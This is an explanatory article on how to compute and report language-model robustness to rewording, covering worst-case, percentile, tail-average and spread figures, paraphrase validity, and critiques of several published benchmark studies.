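# Reporting how robust a language model is to paraphrase and changing inputs: worst-case and quantile figures

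## What a robustness figure summarises

Developers usually measure a language model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that each have a correct answer or a scoring rule. Each question appears in only one wording, and the score is the share of questions the model gets right. But users word the same questions differently, and a model that answers one wording correctly can fail on another. A robustness figure summarises how results vary when the wording changes but the meaning and the correct answer do not. Evaluators use the lowest result, a low percentile, the average of the worst results, or the gap between the best and worst results. These measures differ enough that one report's "worst-case accuracy" can be more than double another's for the same model on the same test, even when both are correct.

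All of these numbers come from the same kind of table. Each row is a question, each column is a wording, and each cell holds the results of one or more runs. A run is one sampled answer to one wording. Models commonly pick each next word partly at random, so two runs on identical text can differ.

### The figures on a small table

The table below shows invented results for four questions under five wordings. Each cell gives the share of ten runs that were correct. The wordings, A to E, are prompt templates, which are instructions wrapped around every question, so rewording the instruction changes the prompt for the whole test.

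| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Question 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| Question 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Question 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.1 |
| **Whole test** | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | |

The bottom row holds one whole-test score per template. The mean is 0.75. The worst-case figure is the lowest score, 0.65, from template C. The best is 0.85, from template D, so the best-minus-worst spread is 0.20. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) proposed the mean and the maximum of such scores as separate metrics for separate purposes. The maximum is useful to a developer who can choose one good instruction and keep using it.

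*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a quantile figure as the smallest score $x$ such that at least a share $p$ of the templates score $x$ or less. In order, the five scores are 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, so the 40th percentile is 0.70. The 5th percentile is 0.65, the same as the minimum, because a single template is already 20% of the five. Under this definition, the 5th percentile can differ from the lowest score only when there are more than twenty templates.

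The tail average, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean over the worst stated share of cases. Over the worst 40% of templates, it is the mean of 0.65 and 0.70, which is 0.675. It is never below the minimum or above the quantile at the same share.

Each of these calculations gives the five templates equal weight, which is a choice. The wording population is the stated distribution that the wordings come from and the figure is meant to apply to. Equal weights match real use only if users, or the developers who write the instructions, pick each of the five templates about equally often.

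### The performance spread

The practice of reporting a spread goes back to Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar of equivalent prompt formats, which differ only in the separator after a label, the spacing, the capitalisation, and whether the answer options carry letters or numerals. They scored several models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten randomly chosen formats for each task. The median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 accuracy points, but LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 points. On a task that sorts short passages into four kinds of stereotype, removing the colons after the labels "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

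Sclar and colleagues called their ten-format spreads lower bounds. This is true of any spread, because adding a format can raise the maximum or lower the minimum but cannot narrow the gap between them. They estimated that going from ten formats to twenty would widen the spread by at least 5 points for about 17% of tasks. A spread therefore means little without the number of formats tested. They proposed that evaluators report a range over plausible formats instead of a single score. Their algorithm, FormatSpread, uses half of an evaluation budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst. On GPT-3.5, a search over 320 formats gave a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The maximum on LLaMA-2-70B was 87.6.

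Newer models still show a spread, though a smaller one in the available measurements. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered six multiple-choice benchmarks with typos, padding, added context and paraphrases. Within a category of alteration, the gap between the best and worst variant averaged 2.95 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.33 for GPT-5 and 12.71 for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. These alterations differ from the 2023 formats, so the smaller numbers don't measure progress. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the variation between prompts to rigid scoring rules that mark correct answers wrong.

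### Template-level and question-level figures

All the figures so far summarise the bottom row of the table and are called template-level. A question-level figure first summarises each question's row, across its wordings, and then combines the questions. The lowest results for the four questions are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.25. Either this average or the worst template's score of 0.65 can fairly be reported as the model's worst-case accuracy over these five wordings.

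| Figure | Template-level | Question-level |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 40th percentile | 0.70 | 0.775 |
| Tail average, worst 40% | 0.675 | 0.51 |
| Best-minus-worst spread | 0.20 | 0.725 |

The two means agree because the order of averaging makes no difference. The two worst cases can only differ in one direction. Write $Y_{ij}$ for the result of question $i$ under template $j$, with $N$ questions in all. A question's lowest result is no higher than its result under any particular template, so for every template $j$

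$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_{k} Y_{ik} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} Y_{ij}.$$

Since this holds for every template, it holds for the worst one. The two sides are equal only if a single template is the worst, or ties for worst, on every question. In the table, a different template scores lowest on each of the four questions, and each template's score averages one failure with three decent results.

Accuracy on the worst template can exceed question-level worst-case accuracy by nearly 100 percentage points. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under each of 100 templates and gets one question wrong per template, a different one each time. It scores 99% on every template, so the spread across templates is zero. Its question-level worst-case accuracy is 0%, because it gets every question wrong under one of the templates.

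The tail average obeys the same inequality, since a question's average over the two worst templates cannot be lower than its average over its own two worst wordings. Percentiles do not obey it. Here the question-level 40th percentile is higher than the template-level one, because each question has one bad wording and already scores fairly well on its second-worst. Percentiles can also be taken over questions, so "the 25th percentile" is undefined unless the report specifies what it is a percentile of. For example, averaging each row and then finding the 25th percentile of the four results gives 0.66, the score of question 4.

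Published data also show that a model's test score can stay nearly constant across templates while the verdicts on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues scored Gemma-2 on the science test ARC-Challenge under twelve templates, with a language model judging correctness, and the whole-test scores had a standard deviation of only about half a point. Human annotators then checked 50 of the questions and reached the same verdict under all twelve templates for 86% of them. Gemma-2 got the other 14% right under some templates and wrong under others. On the harder GPQA Diamond, the verdict was constant for only 52% of the 50 questions checked. Hua and colleagues read these rates as further evidence of stability. The rates support that reading for the average score, but a user who asks one of the other 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions may get a right or wrong answer depending on the template.

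When each cell holds a single right-or-wrong result, the question-level worst case is the share of questions the model gets right under every wording tried. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, call this the reliable share. Their latent share, the share of questions the model gets right under at least one wording, is the question-level best case. The difference between the two is the share of questions whose outcome depends on wording. With typically seven to ten wordings per question, the median difference across models was 55% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. It was 6% on SimpleQA, where most models fail most questions under any wording, so a small difference can mean consistent failure.

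Some tests have no template-level figure to compare with. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, wrote ten paraphrases of each user request and scored the answers by how often a judge preferred them to those of GPT-4 Turbo. The third paraphrase of one request has nothing in common with the third paraphrase of another, so there is no worst template to find. Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 29.18%, but only 9.38% when the worst of the eleven wordings was taken for each request and the results averaged. The gap between the best and worst wordings of a request averaged 45.48 points. This is smaller than the 76 points that Sclar and colleagues found for LLaMA-2-13B, but it doesn't show that Llama-2-70B-chat is the steadier model, because the 76 points is a gap between two whole-task scores rather than an average of per-request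 gaps.

### Wording, decoding and the draw of questions

A low cell in the table may be due to chance rather than the wording. If a model's true success rate on some wording is 0.7, the share correct in ten runs has a standard deviation of about 0.145, so a 0.6 next to a 0.8 in the same row is weak evidence that the two wordings differ in difficulty. The 0.1 and the 0.2s are too low for this explanation. Taking a minimum makes the problem worse, because the lowest of several noisy cells tends to be one that fell below its true rate by chance.

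Separating the effect of wording from that of random decoding requires running each wording more than once. Faghih and colleagues did this with four models on three benchmarks, using seven wordings per question and five runs of each. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, it was more common for one answer to be right and the other wrong when the wordings differed than when the same wording was run twice. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. On this evidence, wording has a real effect, but the effect of decoding is not negligible. Decoding may matter more when there is no single right answer. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in output to repeated sampling from the same model. Romanou and colleagues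 had only one run per cell, so they treat their estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound.

The remaining source of variation is which questions were sampled. Another equally good set of questions would have given a different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes a model that answers 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness and gets 50 right. On a new sample of 100 such questions, the number correct would still vary with a standard deviation of 5. Rerunning the model or rewording the questions doesn't reveal this variation, and only someone who cares about exactly these questions and no others can ignore it. Wang splits the total variance into variance from the questions and variance from the predictions, and includes any differences in prompt formatting in the variance from the predictions. A reader who finds "prediction noise" in a report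 should therefore check whether the wording varied.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, keeps the sources apart with a model that, cut down to the present table, reads

$$\text{result} = \text{overall mean} + \text{question} + \text{wording} + (\text{question} \times \text{wording}) + \text{run}.$$

The wording term is how much a template raises or lowers the score on the whole test, and the interaction term is how much the template's effect on a particular question differs from that overall shift. Averaging over many questions preserves the wording term and mostly cancels the interaction term, so template-level scores vary much less across wordings than scores on individual questions do. In the invented table, the variance across wordings within a question averages 0.069, whereas the variance of the five template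 scores is 0.005.

This also helps reconcile two published results that seem to conflict because they report shares of different variances. Messing found that all the prompt terms together made up 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average score on MMLU, with accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% over four wordings. The interaction largely cancels in that average. Romanou and colleagues found that wording can account for up to half of the variance of a model's individual right-or-wrong results, which includes the full interaction and decoding noise. Their alterations were also harsher and included typos. Either percentage shows how much wording matters only when reported with the quantity it is a percentage of.

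### Input drift and changes of model

Messing's model treats questions and wordings as draws from a population, but treats the language model as fixed. A robustness figure therefore describes one version of one language model on one population of inputs, and either can change.

Changing the model changes the numbers in the cells but not the rows or columns. Faghih and colleagues measured 119 such changes while keeping the wordings fixed. Switching on the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models lowered MMLU accuracy by only 3.0 points on average over six model sizes. But the share of wordings answered correctly rose for 25% of the questions and fell for 32%, and the share of questions answered correctly under every wording fell by 10.9 points.

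Input drift is a change over time in the questions or wordings that users send. The model responds to any given text as it did before, but the relevant rows and columns, or their weights, have changed. If 60% of requests start using template C and 10% use each of the others, the mean falls from 0.75 to 0.70 and the 40th percentile from 0.70 to 0.65, though no cell has changed. The minimum stays at 0.65 because it doesn't depend on how common each wording is. It changes only when a wording enters or leaves the set, and adding a single rare wording can change it.

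A change in the model and a change in its inputs can look the same to users, who start to see more wrong answers in either case. Rerunning the original table on the current model distinguishes them, provided there are enough runs to rule out decoding noise. If the results in the table have changed, the model or its settings changed. Otherwise, a change in inputs is the more likely cause, and the old figure is still correct for the inputs users used to send.

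## Choosing and checking the wordings

Readers can't interpret a quantile figure unless they know which wordings it covers and how much weight each one gets. The 40th percentile of the five template scores in the small table is 0.70. Suppose the evaluator's paraphrasing tool adds two near-copies of template C, the worst of the five, and they also score 0.65. The 40th percentile over the seven templates falls to 0.65, even though the model hasn't changed and the copies show no new kind of failure.

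### Where wordings come from

Logs of real requests are the only direct sample of what users type. They over-represent heavy users and people who have learned which phrasings work on the current system, and they leave out anyone who gave up on it. Someone also has to group the logged requests by meaning. If one user asks how to cancel a subscription and another asks how to stop a payment, the evaluator must decide whether these are the same question and what the correct answer is. Many evaluators cannot get logs. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) worked from linguistic studies instead, because privacy constraints limit access to user data.

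Another option is to ask people to write the wordings. In research on search engines, participants read a description of a situation, called a backstory, and type the query they would use. They never see a reference wording, so they cannot borrow its vocabulary. The wordings depend on whom the researchers recruit. Attentive, paid participants probably produce fewer typos and half-finished sentences than users in a hurry, and the cost keeps the sets small.

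Most published robustness studies use a language model to write the paraphrases, which makes it practical to cover a whole benchmark. Evidence on how generated wordings differ from human ones comes mainly from research on search queries. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) reviews several comparisons of human and generated queries. Both kinds retrieve many of the same documents, but they differ systematically in language and produce different evaluation outcomes. One reviewed study found more syntactic variety in the generated queries, yet concluded that language models are not yet a suitable replacement for human searchers. So varied wordings aren't necessarily realistic. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that human queries were shorter and more often asked "what" questions, though it compared only 51 human queries with 31 generated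 ones.

Language models also produce some kinds of paraphrase more often than others. When Chataigner and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for paraphrases without further guidance, most were formal rewrites or synonym swaps. Few had features of African American English, and even fewer changed only a preposition. These proportions are rough because the software that sorted the paraphrases made many errors. Refusals leave a smaller gap in coverage. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the model generating the paraphrases refused to reword 31 of 53,966 benchmark questions, typically because of explicit content.

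An evaluator can have the generator word queries as particular kinds of users might. In an example from *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025), a language model rewrote a search query about nausea from antibiotics for several user profiles. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of a neural search system's first ten results was 0.35 for the original query and 0.50 for an ordinary paraphrase, but 0.13 for the version for a non-native speaker and 0.10 for the version for a curious child. A single query proves little about search systems in general, but this one shows how a set of ordinary paraphrases could miss the wordings on which a system does badly.

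Fixed edit rules, such as shuffling the answer options or changing the separators, give everyone who applies them the same wordings. But they over-represent changes that are easy to program, and the choice of edits can determine the result. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) applied seven kinds of change to multiple-choice questions and survey items. For each item they measured consistency, the share of variants on which the model gave its most common answer, after mapping relabelled answers back to the original options. On the three datasets with correct answers, consistency averaged 0.94 for paraphrases and for synonym swaps, 0.87 for format changes and 0.49 for changes in option order. A report could present any of these figures as the model's consistency under changes that preserve meaning. Shuffled options matter for a product that answers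 exam papers, but much less for a chat assistant whose users rarely supply lettered options.

A workable compromise is to generate wordings in bulk and compare them with a modest sample of real ones on length, opening words, spelling errors and tone. If the two sets differ, the evaluator can reweight the generated set or narrow the claim from "5th percentile over our users' wordings" to "5th percentile over GPT-4o paraphrases".

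### What makes a wording valid

A valid wording keeps the question's meaning and correct answer, and is something a person might plausibly write. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning usually keeps the answer too, but not always. For example, if a question asks how many words it contains, almost any paraphrase changes the answer.

The hardest judgement is often whether a change rewords the question or asks a new one. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search to recommend products. They measured the overlap between two lists of brands as the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on either. Lists from two runs of the same prompt had an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61. The overlap was 0.288 (95% confidence interval 0.215 to 0.361) for cosmetic rewordings, such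 as "top CRM" for "best CRM" (customer-management software), and 0.135 for rewordings that added a constraint.

Only the cosmetic result is evidence of a robustness problem. A start-up with fewer than 50 people may need different software from a large company, so it may be appropriate for a model to change its list for "CRM for SaaS startup under 50 people". The cosmetic gap is too large to be random variation between runs, although the baseline came from a separate set of prompts. The gap measures consistency rather than accuracy because there is no correct answer to compare against. Jack and colleagues work for a company in this market, and they use the result to argue against a common way of tracking brands in AI answers.

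Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly strict automatic check in *Same Question, Different Answers*. GPT-4.1-mini writes the paraphrases, and a filter drops those that share 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judges whether each remaining paraphrase asks for exactly the same information, and a smaller model tests whether the original and the paraphrase logically imply each other. Five annotators looked at about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the pipeline on 98.0% of those from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from the mathematics test MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Agreement may be lowest on GSM8K because a small slip in a quantity or condition changes the answer.

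Other checks have given lower rates. Mizrahi and colleagues found 90% of their automatic paraphrases valid on one benchmark and 84% on another. Chataigner and colleagues had annotators judge 4,452 paraphrases, each meant to make one specified kind of change. The annotators accepted 62% of DeepSeek's synonym swaps, but only 39% of its changes between active and passive voice and 33% of GPT-4o's. They rejected a paraphrase if it made any other change, even if the meaning stayed the same, so the rejection rates overstate how often the meaning changed.

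Human verdicts on naturalness are unreliable. On synonym swaps, two of the annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.16 and 0.23 for the two generators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Most disagreements in the study were about whether a sentence sounded natural. An automatic check for naturalness can remove the wordings of users whom the generator already under-represents. Chataigner and colleagues rejected paraphrases to which a small language model assigned a much lower probability than the original. This rule reduced agreement with the human verdicts on African American English more than any other rule did, possibly because the small model was biased against the dialect.

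A weak filter also makes results hard to interpret. In the same study, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on abstract algebra questions fell nearly 12% in relative terms after voice changes. But in the sample they checked, annotators had accepted only 43% of the voice changes that passed the filter, so the drop may have little to do with the passive voice.

### How small error rates grow

If each of $n$ wordings has an independent probability $e$ of being faulty, the probability that at least one is faulty is $1-(1-e)^n$.

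| Error rate per wording | 5 wordings | 10 wordings | 20 wordings | 50 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

If 10% of wordings are invalid, a set of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one. If the model fails that wording, the minimum is a failure however well the model did on the other nine. The mean is affected far less, because the invalid 10% can lower it by at most 10 points.

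A low percentile tolerates some invalid wordings, but fewer than one might expect. Suppose a share $v$ of the wordings is invalid and the model scores lower on all of these than on any valid one. As long as $v$ is smaller than $p$, the reported quantile at share $p$ is really the quantile of the valid wordings at share

$$\frac{p-v}{1-v}.$$

With 3% of wordings invalid, the reported 5th percentile is therefore about the 2nd percentile of the valid ones. Once 5% are invalid, the reported figure is the score of an invalid wording and doesn't measure performance on valid ones. Validity rates of 84% or 90% are too low to report a 5th percentile without checking the wordings.

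Invalid paraphrases could in principle account for all the variation across wordings in the verdicts on GPT-4.1's answers in the GSM8K data of Faghih and colleagues. Each question had 8.44 paraphrases on average. If the 7.6% disagreement with annotators is the share of invalid paraphrases, and these are spread independently, about half of the questions have at least one. GPT-4.1's answers received more than one verdict on only 15% of the questions.

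Faghih and colleagues tested this possibility by requiring a second judge, GPT-5, to approve each paraphrase as well. They then recomputed the mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the verdict for the original wording differs from the majority verdict over all wordings. It barely changed for LLaMA-3 8B (13.7% to 13.1%) or GPT-3.5 (12.7% to 12.8%), but fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. They conclude that loose filtering did not cause the instability. That fits the weaker models well, but for the two GPT-4.1 models, stricter filtering removed between a third and a half of the mismatches. Those fractions are based on only a few dozen questions, but a larger relative drop for the GPT-4.1 models makes sense, because the fewer real failures a model has, the larger the share of its apparent failures that come from faulty wordings.

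Scoring errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of correct answers, a question that the model always answers correctly has an 18% chance of being marked wrong at least once in 20 wordings. A perfectly reliable model would then have a question-level worst-case accuracy of about 82%. Each of its template-level scores would fall by only about one point, and the spread between templates would stay small. The opposite error inflates the best case. If the judge wrongly passes 1% of incorrect answers, 18% of the questions that the model never gets right will be marked correct at least once.

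Real errors often cluster, which makes these figures pessimistic. A wrong answer key, for example, turns every correct answer to one question into a failure but doesn't affect other questions. Rechecking also takes less work than the table might suggest. Only failures can lower a minimum, so a person can correct the minimum by reviewing just the failed answers and the wordings that led to them. For a mean or a percentile, the review has to cover every wording or a random sample of them, because discarding invalid wordings only where the model failed raises the score.

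### Rigid scoring and altered questions

Hua and colleagues blame much of the variation between prompts on rigid scoring, a cruder kind of scoring error. To measure its effect, they had GPT-4o write twelve templates for multiple-choice questions and another twelve for each open-ended benchmark. They ran seven models on six benchmarks without random decoding, and scored the results in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options, instead of using its written answer. For two of the open-ended benchmarks, it used scripts to extract the answer and compare it with the correct one. The second method gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and had it judge whether the two answers meant the same.

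Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with about half a point with the judge. The judge also made the ranking of four open models steadier, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the script could already recognise equivalent expressions, and the correlation was 0.96 by either method. These results are good evidence that rigid scoring caused most of the variation on ARC-Challenge. It may also have contributed to the variation that Mizrahi and colleagues reported on BIG-bench, which they scored by exact string matching. The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50.

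A judge model's verdicts can also depend on how its own prompt is worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low agreement between verdicts when a language model paraphrased the judging prompt. Human raters scored the equivalence of those paraphrases at 76 out of 100, so some of the disagreement may come from changes of meaning. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same scores on ARC-Challenge when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so their result there doesn't depend on one judge model, but this doesn't test the effect of rewording the judge's prompt. Evaluators who use a judge should finalize its prompt before testing begins and compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones.

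Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, got less reassuring results when they tested 23 models on MMLU, the reading-comprehension test SQuAD and a clinical test called AMEGA. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each test by replacing words with synonyms, and separately by rearranging sentences, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average and rearrangement by 1.64. The drop from synonyms was statistically significant for 22 of the 23 models. Model rankings on MMLU hardly changed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.98 between the original and synonym versions. Rankings changed more on SQuAD (0.93) and AMEGA (0.89).

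Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions around a question but not the question itself, whereas Kostić and colleagues reworded the question and sometimes its answer options. A model could easily be robust to the first change but not the second. Rigid scoring is also a weaker explanation for the MMLU drop. The scoring was the same before and after the rewording, so any tendency to mark correct answers wrong should have affected both versions, unless the new wording also changed how the models formatted their answers.

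Invalid wordings are a more serious concern. In one example from Kostić and colleagues' paper, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The new wordings no longer name the psychological theories that the original options referred to. Kostić and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to preserve technical terms, but they report no human check of whether it did.

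We can estimate what share of the questions would have to be broken to explain the whole drop. MMLU questions have four options, so if a share $v$ of the rewritten questions became unanswerable and the models guessed at random on those, a model with accuracy $a$ would lose $v(a-0.25)$. GPT-OSS-120b fell by 9.7 points from 86.1%, so $v$ would have to be about 16%. Llama-3.1-8B fell by 8.1 points from 62.8%, which would require about 21%. These shares seem high, since a capable model can probably still connect Abraham Maslow with a "ladder of necessities", so some of the drop is likely to be a real effect of wording. The same formula also gives reason to doubt the paper's finding that larger models are less robust on MMLU. The larger models lost more points, but they started further above chance. Llama-3.3-70B lost 17% of its accuracy above chance, less than the 21% that Llama-3.1-8B lost.

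One experiment could reconcile the two papers. Subject experts would remove the invalid questions from the rewritten MMLU set and restore the original answer options. Researchers would then vary the instructions and the question text separately, and score every answer both rigidly and with a judge. If synonyms still lowered scores on the valid questions under both kinds of scoring, models would be sensitive to question wording even where they are steady under template changes. Without that experiment, 7.72 points is more likely too high than too low as an estimate of how much valid synonyms lower MMLU scores.

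## Worst-case figures

An evaluator can get a "worst-case accuracy" by drawing wordings at random and reporting the lowest result, by searching for wordings that make the model fail, or by proving that no wording in a defined set can push accuracy below some level. The true worst case is the lowest accuracy over every wording in the population. A sampled or searched minimum covers only the wordings that someone tried, so it is normally equal to or higher than the true worst case. It can be lower only if a noisy run or an invalid wording reduces it. A proven bound is always at or below the true worst case.

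Cao and colleagues describe a model's score on the worst of their eleven wordings as a gauge of the lower bound of its performance. The true lower bound may be lower, because testing more wordings can reduce the worst score but never raise it.

Occasionally the set of variations is small enough to test completely. Four answer options have only 24 possible orders, so an evaluator who tries all 24 with random decoding turned off finds the exact minimum score across option orders.

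### How the sampled minimum depends on the number of wordings

Suppose an evaluator draws $k$ wordings at random for each question, and counts the question as right only if the model answers all $k$ correctly. If the model succeeds on a share $s_i$ of the wordings of question $i$, it gets all $k$ right with probability $s_i^k$. The expected worst-case accuracy over $N$ questions is therefore

$$W(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i^k.$$

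The table shows this figure for three invented models, all with a mean accuracy of 95%.

| How the model's failures are spread | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question succeeds on 95% of wordings | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| Half the questions always succeed, half succeed on 90% of wordings | 95% | 80% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| 95% of questions always succeed, 5% always fail | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

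As $k$ grows, the figure approaches the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every wording, which is 0%, 50% and 95% for the three models. The top row shows the fastest possible fall for a mean of 95%, and the bottom row shows the slowest. In the top row, every question has some wording that the model gets wrong, yet worst-case accuracy at $k=20$ is still 36%, so that figure should not be read as the share of questions that are safe under any wording.

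Scores that vary continuously, such as whole-test accuracy or a judge's win rate, need a different calculation. If one more wording is drawn at random after the first $k$, it has a $1/(k+1)$ chance of scoring below the current minimum, because all $k+1$ wordings are equally likely to be the lowest. On average, then, a share $1/(k+1)$ of the population of wordings scores below the sample minimum. The "worst case" is therefore roughly a 17th percentile over five random wordings, a 9th percentile over ten and a 5th percentile over nineteen, but reports use the same name for all three.

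The level is also only an average. With ten wordings, there is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that more than a tenth of the population scores below the minimum.

Template-level minimums fall much more slowly than question-level ones as $k$ grows, because whole-test scores vary less. If template scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected minimum is 72.7% for five templates, 71.9% for ten and 71.3% for twenty. Omitting $k$ from a report therefore matters less for a template-level figure than for a question-level one, which can fall by 40 points over the same range.

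### Whether ten paraphrases are enough

Cao and colleagues were early advocates of reporting how a model performs on the worst wording of a request. Their benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, has ten paraphrases of each request, which GPT-4 wrote and people then reviewed and revised. They tested ChatGPT and six open models, all since replaced by newer ones. On the worst wordings, the seven models had win rates between 4.22% and 9.38%, where 50% means parity with GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% on the worst wordings and 54.86% on the best, so the choice of wording decides whether it looks far weaker than GPT-4 Turbo or slightly stronger.

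They say that ten paraphrases are enough for a stable measure of the variability, and give the evidence in an appendix. For each number of wordings, they took every subset of that size from the eleven available, found the worst and best result in each subset, and averaged each across the subsets.

| Wordings per request | Average worst win rate | Average best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18% | 29.18% |
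| 2 | 21.01% | 37.34% |
| 4 | 15.40% | 45.17% |
| 5 | 13.95% | 47.55% |
| 8 | 11.19% | 52.18% |
| 10 | 9.93% | 54.11% |
| 11 | 9.38% | 54.86% |

The worst-case figure falls by a similar proportion each time the number of wordings doubles: 28% from one to two, 27% from two to four, 27% from four to eight, and 29% from five to ten. Nothing in the table suggests that the fall is slowing. Extrapolating at this rate to 22 wordings gives a figure a little under 7%. Cao and colleagues read the fall as levelling off, and the steps do shrink, from 8.17 points for the second wording to 0.55 for the eleventh. But a figure that is heading for zero has to fall in smaller steps, so the proportional change is more informative.

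Ten paraphrases were therefore enough to show that wording has a large effect on these models, but not to find how low the results go. The 9.38% is better read as roughly an 8th percentile, since about one wording in twelve from the same source would score below the worst of eleven. The subset method is worth copying because it shows how the worst case changes over the full range of $k$ without extra model runs.

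The worst wording also differed between models. Cao and colleagues measured agreement on the ranking of each request's wordings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.238 over all seven models. W is hard to compare across groups of different sizes because unrelated rankings by $m$ models give about $1/m$. Ignoring ties, the average rank correlation between pairs of models is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, or about 0.11 for the seven models. The two Gemma models had a W of 0.548, which Cao and colleagues class as strong agreement, but it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.10. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the wordings on which one model fails are also the worst for another.

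### BenchDrift

BenchDrift, a more recent system described in *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), produced much larger gaps. One language model rewrites each question, and a second discards rewrites that no longer have the original answer. The model under test answers the original and the remaining rewrites, and a judge model scores the answers. The 32 kinds of rewriting range from adding whitespace to recasting an arithmetic problem as a computer program or telling it in the voice of a farmer. Thakur and colleagues tested eight open models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, on 500 questions each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of harder mathematics problems. They switched off random decoding.

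The worst and best cases are calculated for each question and include the original wording. The gap between them averaged 74.7 points across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows results for four of the models on GSM8K, and its last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Worst | Reported | Best | Share of originally correct questions still right under every rewrite |
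|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 40% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 6% |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the scores of the best models depend most on wording, because these models lose far more points from rewriting than they gain. Much of this asymmetry follows from their high starting scores. A model that starts at 94.8% can gain at most 5.2 points but can lose 94.8, so it would show the asymmetry even if it were no more sensitive to wording than the others. The last column is evidence against their conclusion, since GPT-OSS-20B keeps 40% of its correct answers under every rewrite and Mistral-7B keeps 6%.

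The varying number of wordings is a bigger problem for the worst-case figures. Questions had 20.2 wordings on average, but the number ranged from 3 to 92 depending on which kinds of rewriting suited the question. A model with a 95% chance of getting each wording right has an 86% chance of getting them all right on a question with 3 wordings, and a 1% chance on a question with 92. MMLU questions received more wordings than the others, so part of any difference between a model's worst cases on MMLU and GSM8K comes from how the test was built. Drawing the same number of wordings for every question would remove this effect.

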